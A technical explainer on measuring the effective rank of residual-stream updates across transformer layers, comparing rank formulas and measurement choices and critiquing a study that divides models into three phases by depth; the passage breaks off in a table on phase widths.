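# Effective rank of residual-stream updates in transformers, and what it shows about the roles of layers

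## What are residual-stream updates, and what does their effective rank measure?

The effective rank of residual-stream updates measures how many directions a layer of a transformer language model uses when it changes the model's internal vectors. Transformers are the neural networks behind GPT, Llama, Qwen and most other large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one vector of numbers at each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, compute the effective rank of the updates at each layer. It changes with depth, and they hope the changes indicate what different layers do.

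### One token position, one layer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer predicts the next token from the last position, which holds the token "is". An embedding table supplies a starting vector for that token. The vector's length, $d$, stays the same throughout the model and is 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vector in the residual stream after a given layer is the state, $h$.

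A layer has two parts, which act in turn. The attention sublayer computes a vector from the states at this position and the earlier ones, which is how information about "France" can reach the position of "is". The model adds that vector to the state. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feed-forward sublayer) then computes a second vector from the new sum at this position alone, and the model adds that as well. For layer $\ell$:

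$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}, \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$$

With three numbers in place of 4,096: if the state is (2, 0, 1), the attention output (0, 1, 0) and the MLP output (−1, 1, 0), then the update $\Delta$ is (−1, 2, 0) and the new state is (1, 2, 1). (In most current models each sublayer works from a rescaled copy of the state, a step called normalisation, while the stream itself passes through unscaled.)

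After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one per token, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets the top score.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this picture the form that most researchers now use. The state after any layer is the original embedding plus all the updates so far. The stream does no processing of its own, so they treat it as a communication channel that layers "read" from and "write" to, with dimensions that work like memory or bandwidth. This bandwidth is scarce because an MLP typically has four times as many internal neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per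 dimension could already have written to the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this. An update can therefore clear old information as well as add new information, and counting its directions does not distinguish the two.

Given all the updates at a position, we can compute the final state by addition, but each update depends nonlinearly on the state before it. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector at one layer changes what all the later layers compute, so the final state doesn't change by just that vector.

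### From many updates to one number

Effective rank is useful for describing a collection of updates, since a single update is one vector and points in one direction. The collection comes from running the model on a lot of text, recording one layer's update at $n$ token positions, and stacking the vectors as the rows of an $n \times d$ matrix. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) stacked 10 million vectors for each kind of activation they studied, after subtracting the mean.

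The singular value decomposition finds the direction along which the rows spread furthest, then the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to it, and so on, with each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until none remain. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma$, which is zero or positive. When the rows have mean zero, the singular value is proportional to their standard deviation along that direction. Rows that all lie on one line through the origin have a single nonzero singular value, and rows that span a plane have two.

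The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. On real activations, it does little to distinguish layers, because tiny variations and rounding errors leave hardly any singular value at exactly zero. With millions of rows, nearly every layer in Llama 3.1 8B would have a rank at or near 4,096. Counting only singular values above a cut-off would make the result depend on the cut-off.

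Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a soft count instead. They worked in signal processing and wanted a quantity that varies smoothly, so that an algorithm could minimise it, which a whole number does not allow. Their definition has two steps. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, then take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

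The shares add up to one, like probabilities, and their entropy measures how evenly they are spread. The exponential converts the entropy into a count, because $k$ equal shares have entropy $\ln k$, whose exponential is $k$.

Suppose the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1. They sum to 8, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75, and the effective rank is $2^{1.75}$, about 3.4. (Base $e$ gives the same effective rank, provided that the logarithm and the exponential use the same base.) The effective rank is below 4, the number of nonzero singular values, because the values are unequal.

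| Singular values | Ordinary rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.36 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |

The top and bottom rows are the two extremes. Roy and Vetterli proved that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only when a single singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. They also linked the effective rank to a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell on the number of coefficients needed to approximate a random signal. Under this interpretation, the effective rank is the average number of dimensions that matter for the approximation.

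Multiplying the whole matrix of updates by a constant, or rotating it, doesn't change its effective rank. Effective rank therefore doesn't measure how large a layer's updates are or which directions they take. Two layers could have the same effective rank and write to entirely different parts of the stream.

The second row of the table shows that a little noise barely changes the effective rank. Similarly, in a test with a three-by-three matrix, Roy and Vetterli could still use the effective rank to find the right parameter setting after adding noise, while the usual method, based on the smallest singular value, gave almost no guidance. But in 4,096 dimensions, faint noise adds up. If one direction has a singular value of 1 and each of the other 4,095 has a value of 0.01, the effective rank is about 3,760, although the single strong direction holds 71% of the variance. A high effective rank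 in a wide model may therefore come from thousands of weak directions, and does not imply that the layer is doing thousands of separate things.

### Three different "ranks of a layer"

Papers apply the same formula to different matrices and call each result the rank of a layer or of its representations. The results can be very different depending on the matrix.

Some researchers stack the states. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), for example, uses the token positions of a 32,000-token prompt as rows and measures the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. The result describes everything the stream has accumulated, including the embedding and the contributions of all earlier layers. Stacking the updates instead isolates what one layer contributed. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token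 Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured states and updates separately in eight models, and the two curves have different shapes.

Another approach studies the layer as a map from input to output, rather than the vectors it produces. The layer's Jacobian is a $d \times d$ matrix that describes how small changes to the state before the layer affect the state after it. Its effective rank measures how many independent small changes pass through the layer. Because the layer adds its update to the old state, giving $h + \Delta$, this Jacobian is the identity matrix, which has full rank, plus the Jacobian of the update. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) shows that, in networks at random initialisation, this direct path for the old state restores rank that the layer's own computation loses. The paper treats the Jacobian of the whole network, the Jacobian of a single layer's computation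 and the states themselves as three separate measurements.

Two hypothetical layers show how the effective rank of a layer's updates can differ from that of its map. Suppose a layer adds the same vector at every position. All the rows of its update matrix are equal, so the effective rank is 1 if the mean isn't subtracted. But any small change to the input state passes through unchanged, so the map has effective rank 4,096, and the states keep their spread. Now suppose a layer only erases the component of the state along one direction. Its updates also have effective rank 1, but its map has effective rank 4,095. The effective rank of the updates is therefore the same for a layer that adds a constant and one that deletes information.

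Measurements on a real model differ just as much. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues put the effective rank of the states at around 90% of the 4,096 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for the same model and found an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack of layers composed into one map. Some of the gap arises because Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values before normalising them, which lowers the result. Most of it arises because the two papers measure different things. The states vary in thousands of directions across texts, but only about seven kinds of small change at the bottom of the network have much effect at the top. Training produces much of this narrowing. In OLMo 3 7B, which has published training checkpoints, the effective rank for the whole stack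 fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of training.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) bases another variant on a map from the state at one layer to the final token scores, so it counts only directions that change the output. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) apply the formula to the weight matrices that write to the stream, which describes the directions available to a layer before it processes any text. The update matrix is the relevant one for studying what a layer contributes on actual text, although a direction in the updates may have no effect on the output.

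### Reading tokens out of a state

Effective rank does not measure the content of updates, so researchers who want to connect it with next-token prediction also use a lens, a procedure that converts an intermediate state into scores for tokens.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the state after a middle layer, as if the network ended there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) notes that this amounts to setting every later update to zero. The method works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text, and in BLOOM and OPT 125M the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. The paper gives two possible reasons for the failures: later updates may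 be far from zero on average, so leaving them out gives the unembedding a kind of vector it never normally receives, and the same feature may lie along different directions at different depths. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, also warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

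A learned lens corrects for both problems. For each layer it has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and it applies the final readout to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of to $h_\ell$. The vector stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix translates the directions used at that layer into those the unembedding reads. Training leaves the model's weights frozen and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct next token, learning facts that the model lacks would not bring the lens closer to its target. Belrose and colleagues, who call their version the tuned lens, also found the directions that most affected the lens and removed them from the model's states. This tended to shift the model's output disproportionately, which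 is decent evidence that lens and model depend on similar features. Still, the lens shows how well the final answer can be predicted from a state, not that the model has settled on it. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to Pythia-6.9B and found that more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer came from the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus. Nearly 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer.

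Lombardo and colleagues interpret the change in effective rank across depth, together with learned-lens readings, as suggesting that layers first introduce candidate next tokens, then sort them, then write out the winner. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. It is not obvious how to infer a layer's role from the number of directions its updates use. A layer that chooses between "yes" and "no" might need only one direction. A layer that writes out the final token might also need only one direction at any given position, but it would use many across a varied corpus because so many different tokens come next.

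## How do measurement choices change the number?

Two research groups could measure the effective rank of the same layer of the same model on the same text and get results that differ by a factor of a hundred. The result depends on which formula they use, whether they subtract the mean, which token positions they put in the same matrix, and several smaller choices. Some of these choices move the whole curve of effective rank across layers up or down, while others can change which layer appears to have the highest rank.

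### The formula

Roy and Vetterli's effective rank uses each singular value's share of the total. Many researchers use the squares instead, $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$, which for rows with mean zero are proportional to the variance along each direction. Squaring makes large values dominate, so the count comes out lower. The participation ratio and the stable rank are also built from the squares:

$$\text{squared effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

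$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have squares 16, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 22. The participation ratio is 484/274, about 1.8, and the stable rank is 22/16, about 1.4. The table adds two wider cases. The first is the spectrum from the previous section, which has one strong direction and 4,095 directions a hundredth as strong. The second has 100 equal singular values.

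| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | One strong, 4,095 faint | 100 equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 3.4 | 3,760 | 100 |
| Squared effective rank | 2.3 | 20 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 1.8 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 1.4 | 1.4 | 100 |

All four measures agree when the directions are equally strong, but they give different weight to weak ones. Suppose one layer's updates had the middle spectrum and the next layer's had the spectrum on the right. The effective rank would fall from 3,760 to 100, while the participation ratio would rise from 2 to 100. So the choice of formula can change whether a curve rises or falls across layers, as well as its height.

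Some papers plot an entropy and never convert it to a count. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use matrix-based entropy, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \ln \sum_i q_i^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi entropy of the squared singular values, normalized to sum to 1, is the logarithm of a rank measure that depends on the order $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, that measure approaches the effective rank computed from squared singular values. At $\alpha = 2$ it is the participation ratio, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it approaches the stable rank. Taking the logarithm also makes changes look smaller. With natural logarithms, a tenfold rise in rank from 100 to 1,000 raises the entropy only from 4.6 to 6.9.

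Roy and Vetterli's unsquared version is never lower than the squared one, because squaring makes the shares less even. Skean and colleagues state a theorem with the inequality reversed, but singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 are a counterexample, giving 3.4 for the unsquared version and 2.3 for the squared one. In the proof, they rescale the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, but still treat the eigenvalues as the squares of the singular values. Their measured entropies don't depend on the theorem, but it can't be relied on to convert between the two quantities.

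A few papers count the directions above a cut-off, so their number depends on the cut-off chosen. In *GRADE*, which uses gradients to detect questions that a model can't answer, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that one matrix had rank 269 with a cut-off of $10^{-4}$ and 299 with a cut-off of $10^{-5}$, so they switched to the stable rank. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses the name "effective rank" for a count with a threshold $\epsilon$, which is 0.05 in its main results. The count falls steadily as the threshold rises, and at 0.20 only one direction remains for Llama and Gemma.

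### Subtracting the mean

That one remaining direction was the mean. If $X$ is a matrix with $n$ updates as its rows, $\mu$ is their mean and $C$ is their covariance, then

$$\frac{1}{n} X^\top X = C + \mu\mu^\top$$

Subtracting the mean from every row (centring) removes the last term, which points entirely along $\mu$. This changes the measures a lot if the mean is long compared with the variation around it. Suppose a layer's updates vary with standard deviation 1 along each of 100 directions and share a constant vector of length 30 perpendicular to them all. Every measure in the table gives 100 after centring, but without it the effective rank is 59 and the participation ratio is 1.2.

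Centring makes sense for studying how a layer's output varies with the text, since a vector that is the same everywhere carries no information about which text the model is processing. But the constant vector is still part of what the layer writes, and it affects later layers. If a layer adds exactly the same vector at every position, centring reduces all the singular values to zero and leaves the effective rank undefined. On a computer, the calculation might instead return the effective rank of the rounding errors, which could be high.

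Centring can mean subtracting each neuron's mean across inputs or subtracting each input's mean across neurons, and the results generally differ. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) recommends the first for studying how a system represents a set of inputs. LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2, does the second inside the model, so researchers still need to centre the data. They also have to choose between one mean for the whole corpus and a separate mean for each prompt. Subtracting a prompt's own mean also removes whatever its tokens have in common, such as their language or topic.

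### Which token positions share a matrix

Pooled rank uses token positions from many texts as the rows of one matrix, while within-prompt rank uses only the positions of a single prompt. The two can differ greatly even when nothing else changes, because a layer can write along few directions on any one text but many across a corpus. Suppose a layer writes along four equally strong directions on each of 1,000 prompts. If no two prompts share a direction, the within-prompt rank is 4 for every prompt and the pooled rank is 4,000. If all the prompts use the same four directions, both ranks are 4.

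Within-prompt rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the prompt (or that number minus one, after centring), because a matrix can't have more nonzero singular values than rows. Skean and colleagues removed WikiText passages with fewer than 30 tokens, but a 30-token prompt still limits the rank to 30, however wide the model is. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, they found that raw entropy rose with prompt length and that a normalised version grew more slowly. *Head Dimension Matters* also measures within prompts, but its prompts are 32,000 tokens long, so the model's width sets the limit instead.

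Prompt length can affect the result well below this limit. In the GRADE study, Wang and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly even with retrieved documents in the prompt, and found that the rank of the model's MLP activations had a correlation of 0.59 with input length. Dividing the stable rank of the gradient by that of the activations reduced the correlation to 0.18, because longer inputs raise both. Anyone comparing within-prompt rank across datasets should hold length fixed, or they may only be measuring which dataset has longer prompts.

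The content of the text matters too. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens in a prompt with repeats of its other tokens, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Replacing them with random tokens from the vocabulary raised entropy, mostly in the first few layers. The repeated names and brackets in source code might therefore be enough to give it a different curve from encyclopedia articles.

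Some measurements reduce each text to a single row. Skean and colleagues average the token vectors of each prompt and compare the averages to get what they call dataset entropy. Chun and colleagues take the last token of each sentence. Both methods measure differences between texts and leave out variation between positions in the same text.

### Long and short rows

A row's influence on the singular values grows with its length, so a few very long vectors can largely determine the result. Many language models produce extremely large vectors, called massive activations, at one position, usually the first token, and these persist through the middle layers. If 1,000 rows of length 1 are spread evenly over 100 directions, adding one row of length 300 in a new direction lowers the effective rank from 100 to 21 and the participation ratio from 100 to 1.02.

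Rescaling every row to length 1 restores the effective rank to about 101. This suits the question of how many directions a layer uses at a typical position, but it gives positions where the layer barely changes the state as much weight as positions where it rewrites it. Dropping outliers keeps the remaining lengths intact but needs a rule, such as excluding the first token or all rows above a certain length, and the rule should be the same at every layer. The order of rescaling and centring also matters, because one very long row can pull the mean far from all the other rows.

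Differences in length among a layer's update vectors affect the effective rank, but the vectors' overall scale does not. These differences can depend on the architecture. Lombardo and colleagues note that some models normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. This makes the vectors more similar in length before analysis, so using raw vectors may affect the results differently for two families of models.

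### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can compute an effective rank for each prompt or batch and then average the results, as *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) does for batches of tokens. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* averages the singular values first. For each point in the network, it sorts every example's singular values from largest to smallest, averages these lists across 300 examples and three training runs, and computes one effective rank from the average list.

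Averaging singular values across prompts before computing effective rank gives more weight to prompts with larger activations. Suppose one prompt has singular values 4, 0, 0, 0 and another has 1, 1, 1, 1. Their effective ranks are 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. Averaging the singular values first gives 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which has an effective rank of 2.9. If the first prompt's vectors were ten times longer, the mean of the ranks would still be 2.5, but the effective rank of the averaged values would drop to 1.4 because the first prompt would dominate the average.

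Neither procedure produces a pooled rank, because a sorted list of singular values doesn't include their directions. The 1,000 prompts, each with four directions that no other prompt shares, would still give 4 under both.

### How many tokens

A small sample underestimates the number of directions. Chun and colleagues worked out by how much for the participation ratio. Let $\gamma$ be the true value, which an unlimited supply of inputs and neurons would give, and let $\gamma_{\text{naive}}$ be the value from a matrix with $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons. On average,

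$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The approximation assumes centred data, rows of similar length, columns of similar length, and large values of all three quantities. The $1/Q$ term comes from neuroscience, where experiments record only some of the neurons in a brain region. In a language model, researchers can record every dimension of the residual stream, so only the term for the number of tokens matters.

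If sample size is the only source of error, a true dimension of 500 is measured as 250 from 500 tokens and as 495 from 50,000. Small samples also shrink the differences between layers. From 500 tokens, a layer with a true dimension of 100 appears to have 83 and one with 1,000 appears to have 333, so a tenfold difference becomes a fourfold one. The order of the layers stays the same if each is measured on the same number of tokens.

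The bias comes from pairing each row with itself. When all rows have the same length, the uncentred participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of rows. The usual calculation includes self-pairs, which make up $1/P$ of all pairs and always have a cosine of exactly 1. Pairs of different rows, spread evenly over $\gamma$ directions, have an average squared cosine of $1/\gamma$. The overall average is therefore almost exactly $1/P + 1/\gamma$.

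The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues excludes self-pairs by averaging only over distinct rows and columns. Centring brings in products of up to four rows, so the method needs at least four inputs, but it doesn't require the assumptions behind the approximation. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is itself biased. On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the estimator recovered that value over a wide range of sample sizes, even with added noise.

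The language-model test used a Llama 3 base model with 4,096 dimensions and took the last-token state of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The dimension was calculated separately for each language and then averaged. With fewer sentences, the uncorrected value for the last layer shrank. Correcting only for the number of inputs worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for the number of neurons worked as badly as no correction, as expected when every dimension is recorded. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected curve across layers was far too low but kept its overall shape. The corrected curve showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected one had hidden.

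The 483 sentences used for Llama were separate inputs, but tokens from the same document resemble one another. This means 50,000 tokens from 25 long documents carry less information than 50,000 tokens from 50,000 documents. If $P$ is the token count, the formula will understate the bias for such samples.

This correction applies to the participation ratio but not directly to effective rank. It works because $\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2$ and $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ are both sums of products of entries from a few rows, so one can drop the terms that repeat a row. Effective rank uses entropy, which contains the logarithm of every share and can't be written as a finite sum of such products. Chun and colleagues note that the same approach can estimate sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues. Those sums would give more information about the spectrum, but computing an effective rank from them would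 take a further approximation.

The bias in effective rank depends heavily on the spectrum. When random Gaussian rows spread evenly over 500 directions, the true value of both effective rank and the participation ratio is 500. Random-matrix theory gives an effective rank of about 402 from 500 rows and 499 from 50,000, while the participation ratio gives 250 and 495, so effective rank is less biased here. With one strong direction and 4,095 faint ones, the participation ratio is less biased. Its true value is 2.0, so its error is likely to be small, whereas the true effective rank is 3,760 and 500 rows cannot give a value above 500. With 10 million vectors at a width of 4,096, as in the measurements by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the bias is negligible for either measure.

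For smaller samples, a practical check is to compute the effective rank on more and more tokens until it stops rising. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* runs this kind of check on its thresholded count, using 50, 100 and 200 samples. At 200 samples the count is below a quarter of its maximum, and the paper concludes that sample size does not limit it. Being well below the maximum is weak evidence for that, though. By the approximation above, a true participation ratio of 50 would be estimated as 40 from 200 samples, which is 20% too low even though it is only a fifth of the maximum.

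Resampling doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper drew 200 bootstrap samples, picking rows at random with replacement, and the counts varied by only one or two. But a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so its rank tends to be lower than the full sample's, which may already be too low. The estimate can therefore be stable across bootstrap samples and still be wrong.

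### What a paper must state

Many of these problems matter less when researchers apply the same procedure to everything they compare. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight copies of a 768-dimensional model that differed only in initialisation and training data order. The participation ratio of the early layers was between 98 and 107 in the five successful runs and between 30 and 46 in the three that failed. That gap is much larger than the spread among the successful runs. However, Oskin's 103 is not directly comparable to an effective rank of 103 from another paper.

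The left-hand column below lists the information a reader needs to compare rank curves between papers. The right-hand column gives what Lombardo and colleagues report about theirs.

| What to state | Lombardo and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which vectors: updates or states, and where in the layer | Both, for each whole layer |
| Formula, including whether it squares the singular values | "Effective rank", with no formula |
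| Whether and how the mean was subtracted | Not stated |
| Text source, and number of tokens and prompts in each matrix | 16 million held-out tokens from six sources; matrix size not stated |
| Treatment of row lengths and outliers | Not stated |
| Order of averaging | Averaged "over tokens and batches" |
| Check on sample size | Not stated |

The averaging can't be over individual tokens, because a single token's update always has effective rank 1, so each matrix must have held a group of tokens. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, such as Qwen2.5-32B, the effective rank could be at most 2,048 if that group was a single 2,048-token sequence, and at most 5,120 if it was the whole corpus. The height of the curves is therefore hard to interpret. Their shape is more reliable if the procedure was the same at every layer, but a layer with many weak directions could still peak under one formula and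 not under another. Recomputing the curves from the same activations with the participation ratio, and with rows rescaled to equal length, would show whether the peak depends on those choices.

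## How does the rank of updates change from the first layer to the last?

In the eight models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, the effective rank of the updates rises over the early layers and peaks somewhere in the middle. In seven of the eight, it then falls towards the last layer. The effective rank of the states also rises early, but then stays roughly level to the end. The study divides each network into three phases, and it sets the boundaries from a third curve, not from either rank. This curve follows the directions that a learned lens reads from the state.

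### Models and text

The models come from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2. The Qwen2.5 models have 1.5 billion parameters (28 layers), 7 billion (28 layers), 14 billion (48 layers) and 32 billion (64 layers). The OLMo2 models have 1 billion (16 layers), 7 billion (32 layers), 13 billion (40 layers) and 32 billion (64 layers). The team trained a tuned lens for every layer on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles, and then measured ranks, lengths and angles on held-out text.

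The token counts in the paper are inconsistent. The lens training set has 226 million tokens, but 500 training steps of $2^{18}$ tokens add up to 131 million. The held-out set has 16 million tokens according to the text and 18.66 million according to the table. These discrepancies probably don't affect the curves, but the choice of text might, because two web scrapes, CommonCrawl and C4, supply 86% of the held-out tokens. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 3,140 for the states on Chinese text and 2,000 on code from GitHub.

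### Rank of the updates and rank of the states

| | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of updates | Rises | Peaks (8 of 8 models) | Falls (7 of 8) |
| Effective rank of states | Rises, peaking near the end of the phase | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Similarity of neighbouring readout subspaces | Rises | Roughly level | Falls |
| Length of updates | Grows | Grows | Grows sharply, up to tenfold |
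| Absolute cosine between update and state | Small | Lowest (7 of 8) | Highest (8 of 8) |
| MLP output length relative to attention | 2.4–3.2 in Qwen2.5, more balanced in OLMo2 | More balanced | MLP larger in both families |

The paper's abstract describes an effective rank that "expands, stabilizes, and concentrates" over the three phases, but this combines two curves. The rank of the states expands and stabilises, and only the rank of the updates falls at the end. Lombardo and colleagues found that the late layers write along fewer directions while the states keep roughly the ones they had. A late fall in state rank would instead mean that the model was discarding directions.

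Update rank and state rank can change differently across layers because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. A layer that writes along few directions doesn't erase the others, so update rank can fall while state rank stays level. Update rank can also keep rising after state rank has levelled off, if a layer spreads its updates over directions that the states already use. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the only model whose state rank doesn't stay level. It dips by about 80 dimensions, or 5% of the model's width, in the middle phase. Lombardo and colleagues attribute the dip to the model's small size.

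Update rank peaks in the middle phase, but this locates the peak only roughly, because that phase covers 59% of the network on average. A peak at 30% of depth would fit the finding as well as one at 70%. The result is unlikely to be a coincidence, since all eight peaks would land in the middle phase only about 1.5% of the time if they fell at random layers.

There is also some doubt about what the rank curves measure. The paper leaves out the formula and links to the tuned lens code but not to code for its own measurements. An earlier paper by the same team, *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026), cites Roy and Vetterli for effective rank, also without a formula, and applies it to the lens matrices of the OLMo models. It reports a mean effective rank below 3% of the width and a mean participation ratio near half the width. This can't happen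 under Roy and Vetterli's definition, because a matrix's effective rank is never lower than its participation ratio. The team must have computed at least one of the two in some other way. If the same code produced the update curves, they may show a measure other than Roy and Vetterli's, perhaps one more sensitive to the strongest direction.

The late fall in rank could also arise because the updates within a layer differ in length. OLMo2 provides a partial check because it normalises each sublayer's output, which keeps these lengths fairly similar. At least three OLMo2 models show the late fall, since at most one of the eight models lacks it. Uneven lengths are therefore unlikely to be the main cause in OLMo2, although they could still contribute in Qwen2.5.

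### Finding the phase boundaries

The lens in this study multiplies the state by $I + A_\ell$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so $A_\ell$ holds only the correction that training added to the logit lens at layer $\ell$. The right singular vectors of $A_\ell$ are perpendicular directions in the state, ordered by how strongly $A_\ell$ acts on them. The top $k$ span the readout subspace.

The team then measured how similar each layer's readout subspace is to the next layer's, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle that any direction in one subspace makes with any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on, up to $k$ angles. The similarity is their mean cosine:

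$$\text{similarity}_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}\cos\theta_r^{(\ell)}$$

A floor and a wall, for example, share the line where they meet and are otherwise at right angles, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their similarity is 0.5. Identical subspaces score 1. In a wide model, two random subspaces score about 0.33 if each takes up 15% of the dimensions, and about 0.64 if each takes up 50%. A large $k$ therefore leaves less contrast between layers, while a small $k$ leaves out much of the correction. The team chose 5%, 10% and 15% of the width as a compromise.

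To find the boundaries, they smoothed the similarity curve with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of two layers, then split it at the middle layer. They drew a straight line from the start of the curve to the middle and placed the first boundary at the layer where the curve is farthest from that line. They repeated this from the middle to the end for the second boundary. Each final boundary is the most common result across the three values of $k$, or the median if all three results differ.

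On average, the first phase takes up 19.8% of the layers, the middle phase 59.0% and the last phase 21.2%, with standard deviations of 6.9, 12.4 and 8.6 percentage points. The boundaries hardly depend on $k$. When the team varied $k$ from 1% to 50% of the width, the estimates for a given model had a standard deviation of at most 3.9% of depth. But all these estimates use the same lenses, smoothing and cut at the middle.

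The method places one boundary in each half of any curve, even one without distinct phases. If the similarity followed a parabola that peaked at the middle layer, the boundaries would fall at 25% and 75% of depth, giving phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each of these widths is within one standard deviation of its reported average. The average widths are therefore weak evidence for three distinct phases rather than a smooth rise and fall.

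Lombardo and colleagues tested whether the similarity curve has a single hump by fitting four families of curves. Two of them, the generalised normal and an asymmetric version of it, must have one hump, while the Beta and the Kumaraswamy can take other shapes. The fits explained at least 90% of the variation in most models and at least 75% in all of them, and the more flexible families did no better. However, none of the four families can have two separate peaks inside the network, so this comparison could not have revealed a second peak. The researchers also did not compare three phases with two or four.

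Just before the end of the network, the logit lens works almost as well as a learned lens, so $A_\ell$ has little to correct and is close to zero. The leading directions of such a matrix can be nearly arbitrary, and the similarity score ignores the matrix's size. Part of the final descent could therefore come from poorly determined directions in the last layer or two.

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, found a change at about the same depth as the second boundary without using lenses. They took the leading directions of the states themselves, with one vector per text, and followed that subspace from layer to layer. In six base language models, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, the subspace's path bends most sharply at 78% of depth on average, close to the 79% average at which Lombardo's last phase begins. The agreement is more informative because Jiang and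 colleagues didn't restrict their search to the second half of the network. But their measure of curvature also rises when the steps between layers get shorter, so the peak could mark a stretch where the subspace moves slowly.

### Deeper models

Within each model family, the team fitted a straight line to the width of each phase against the number of layers in the model. The slope is how much the phase widens, in layers, for each layer added to the model.

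| Phase | Qwen2.5 | OLMo2 | If every phase kept its average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Last | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

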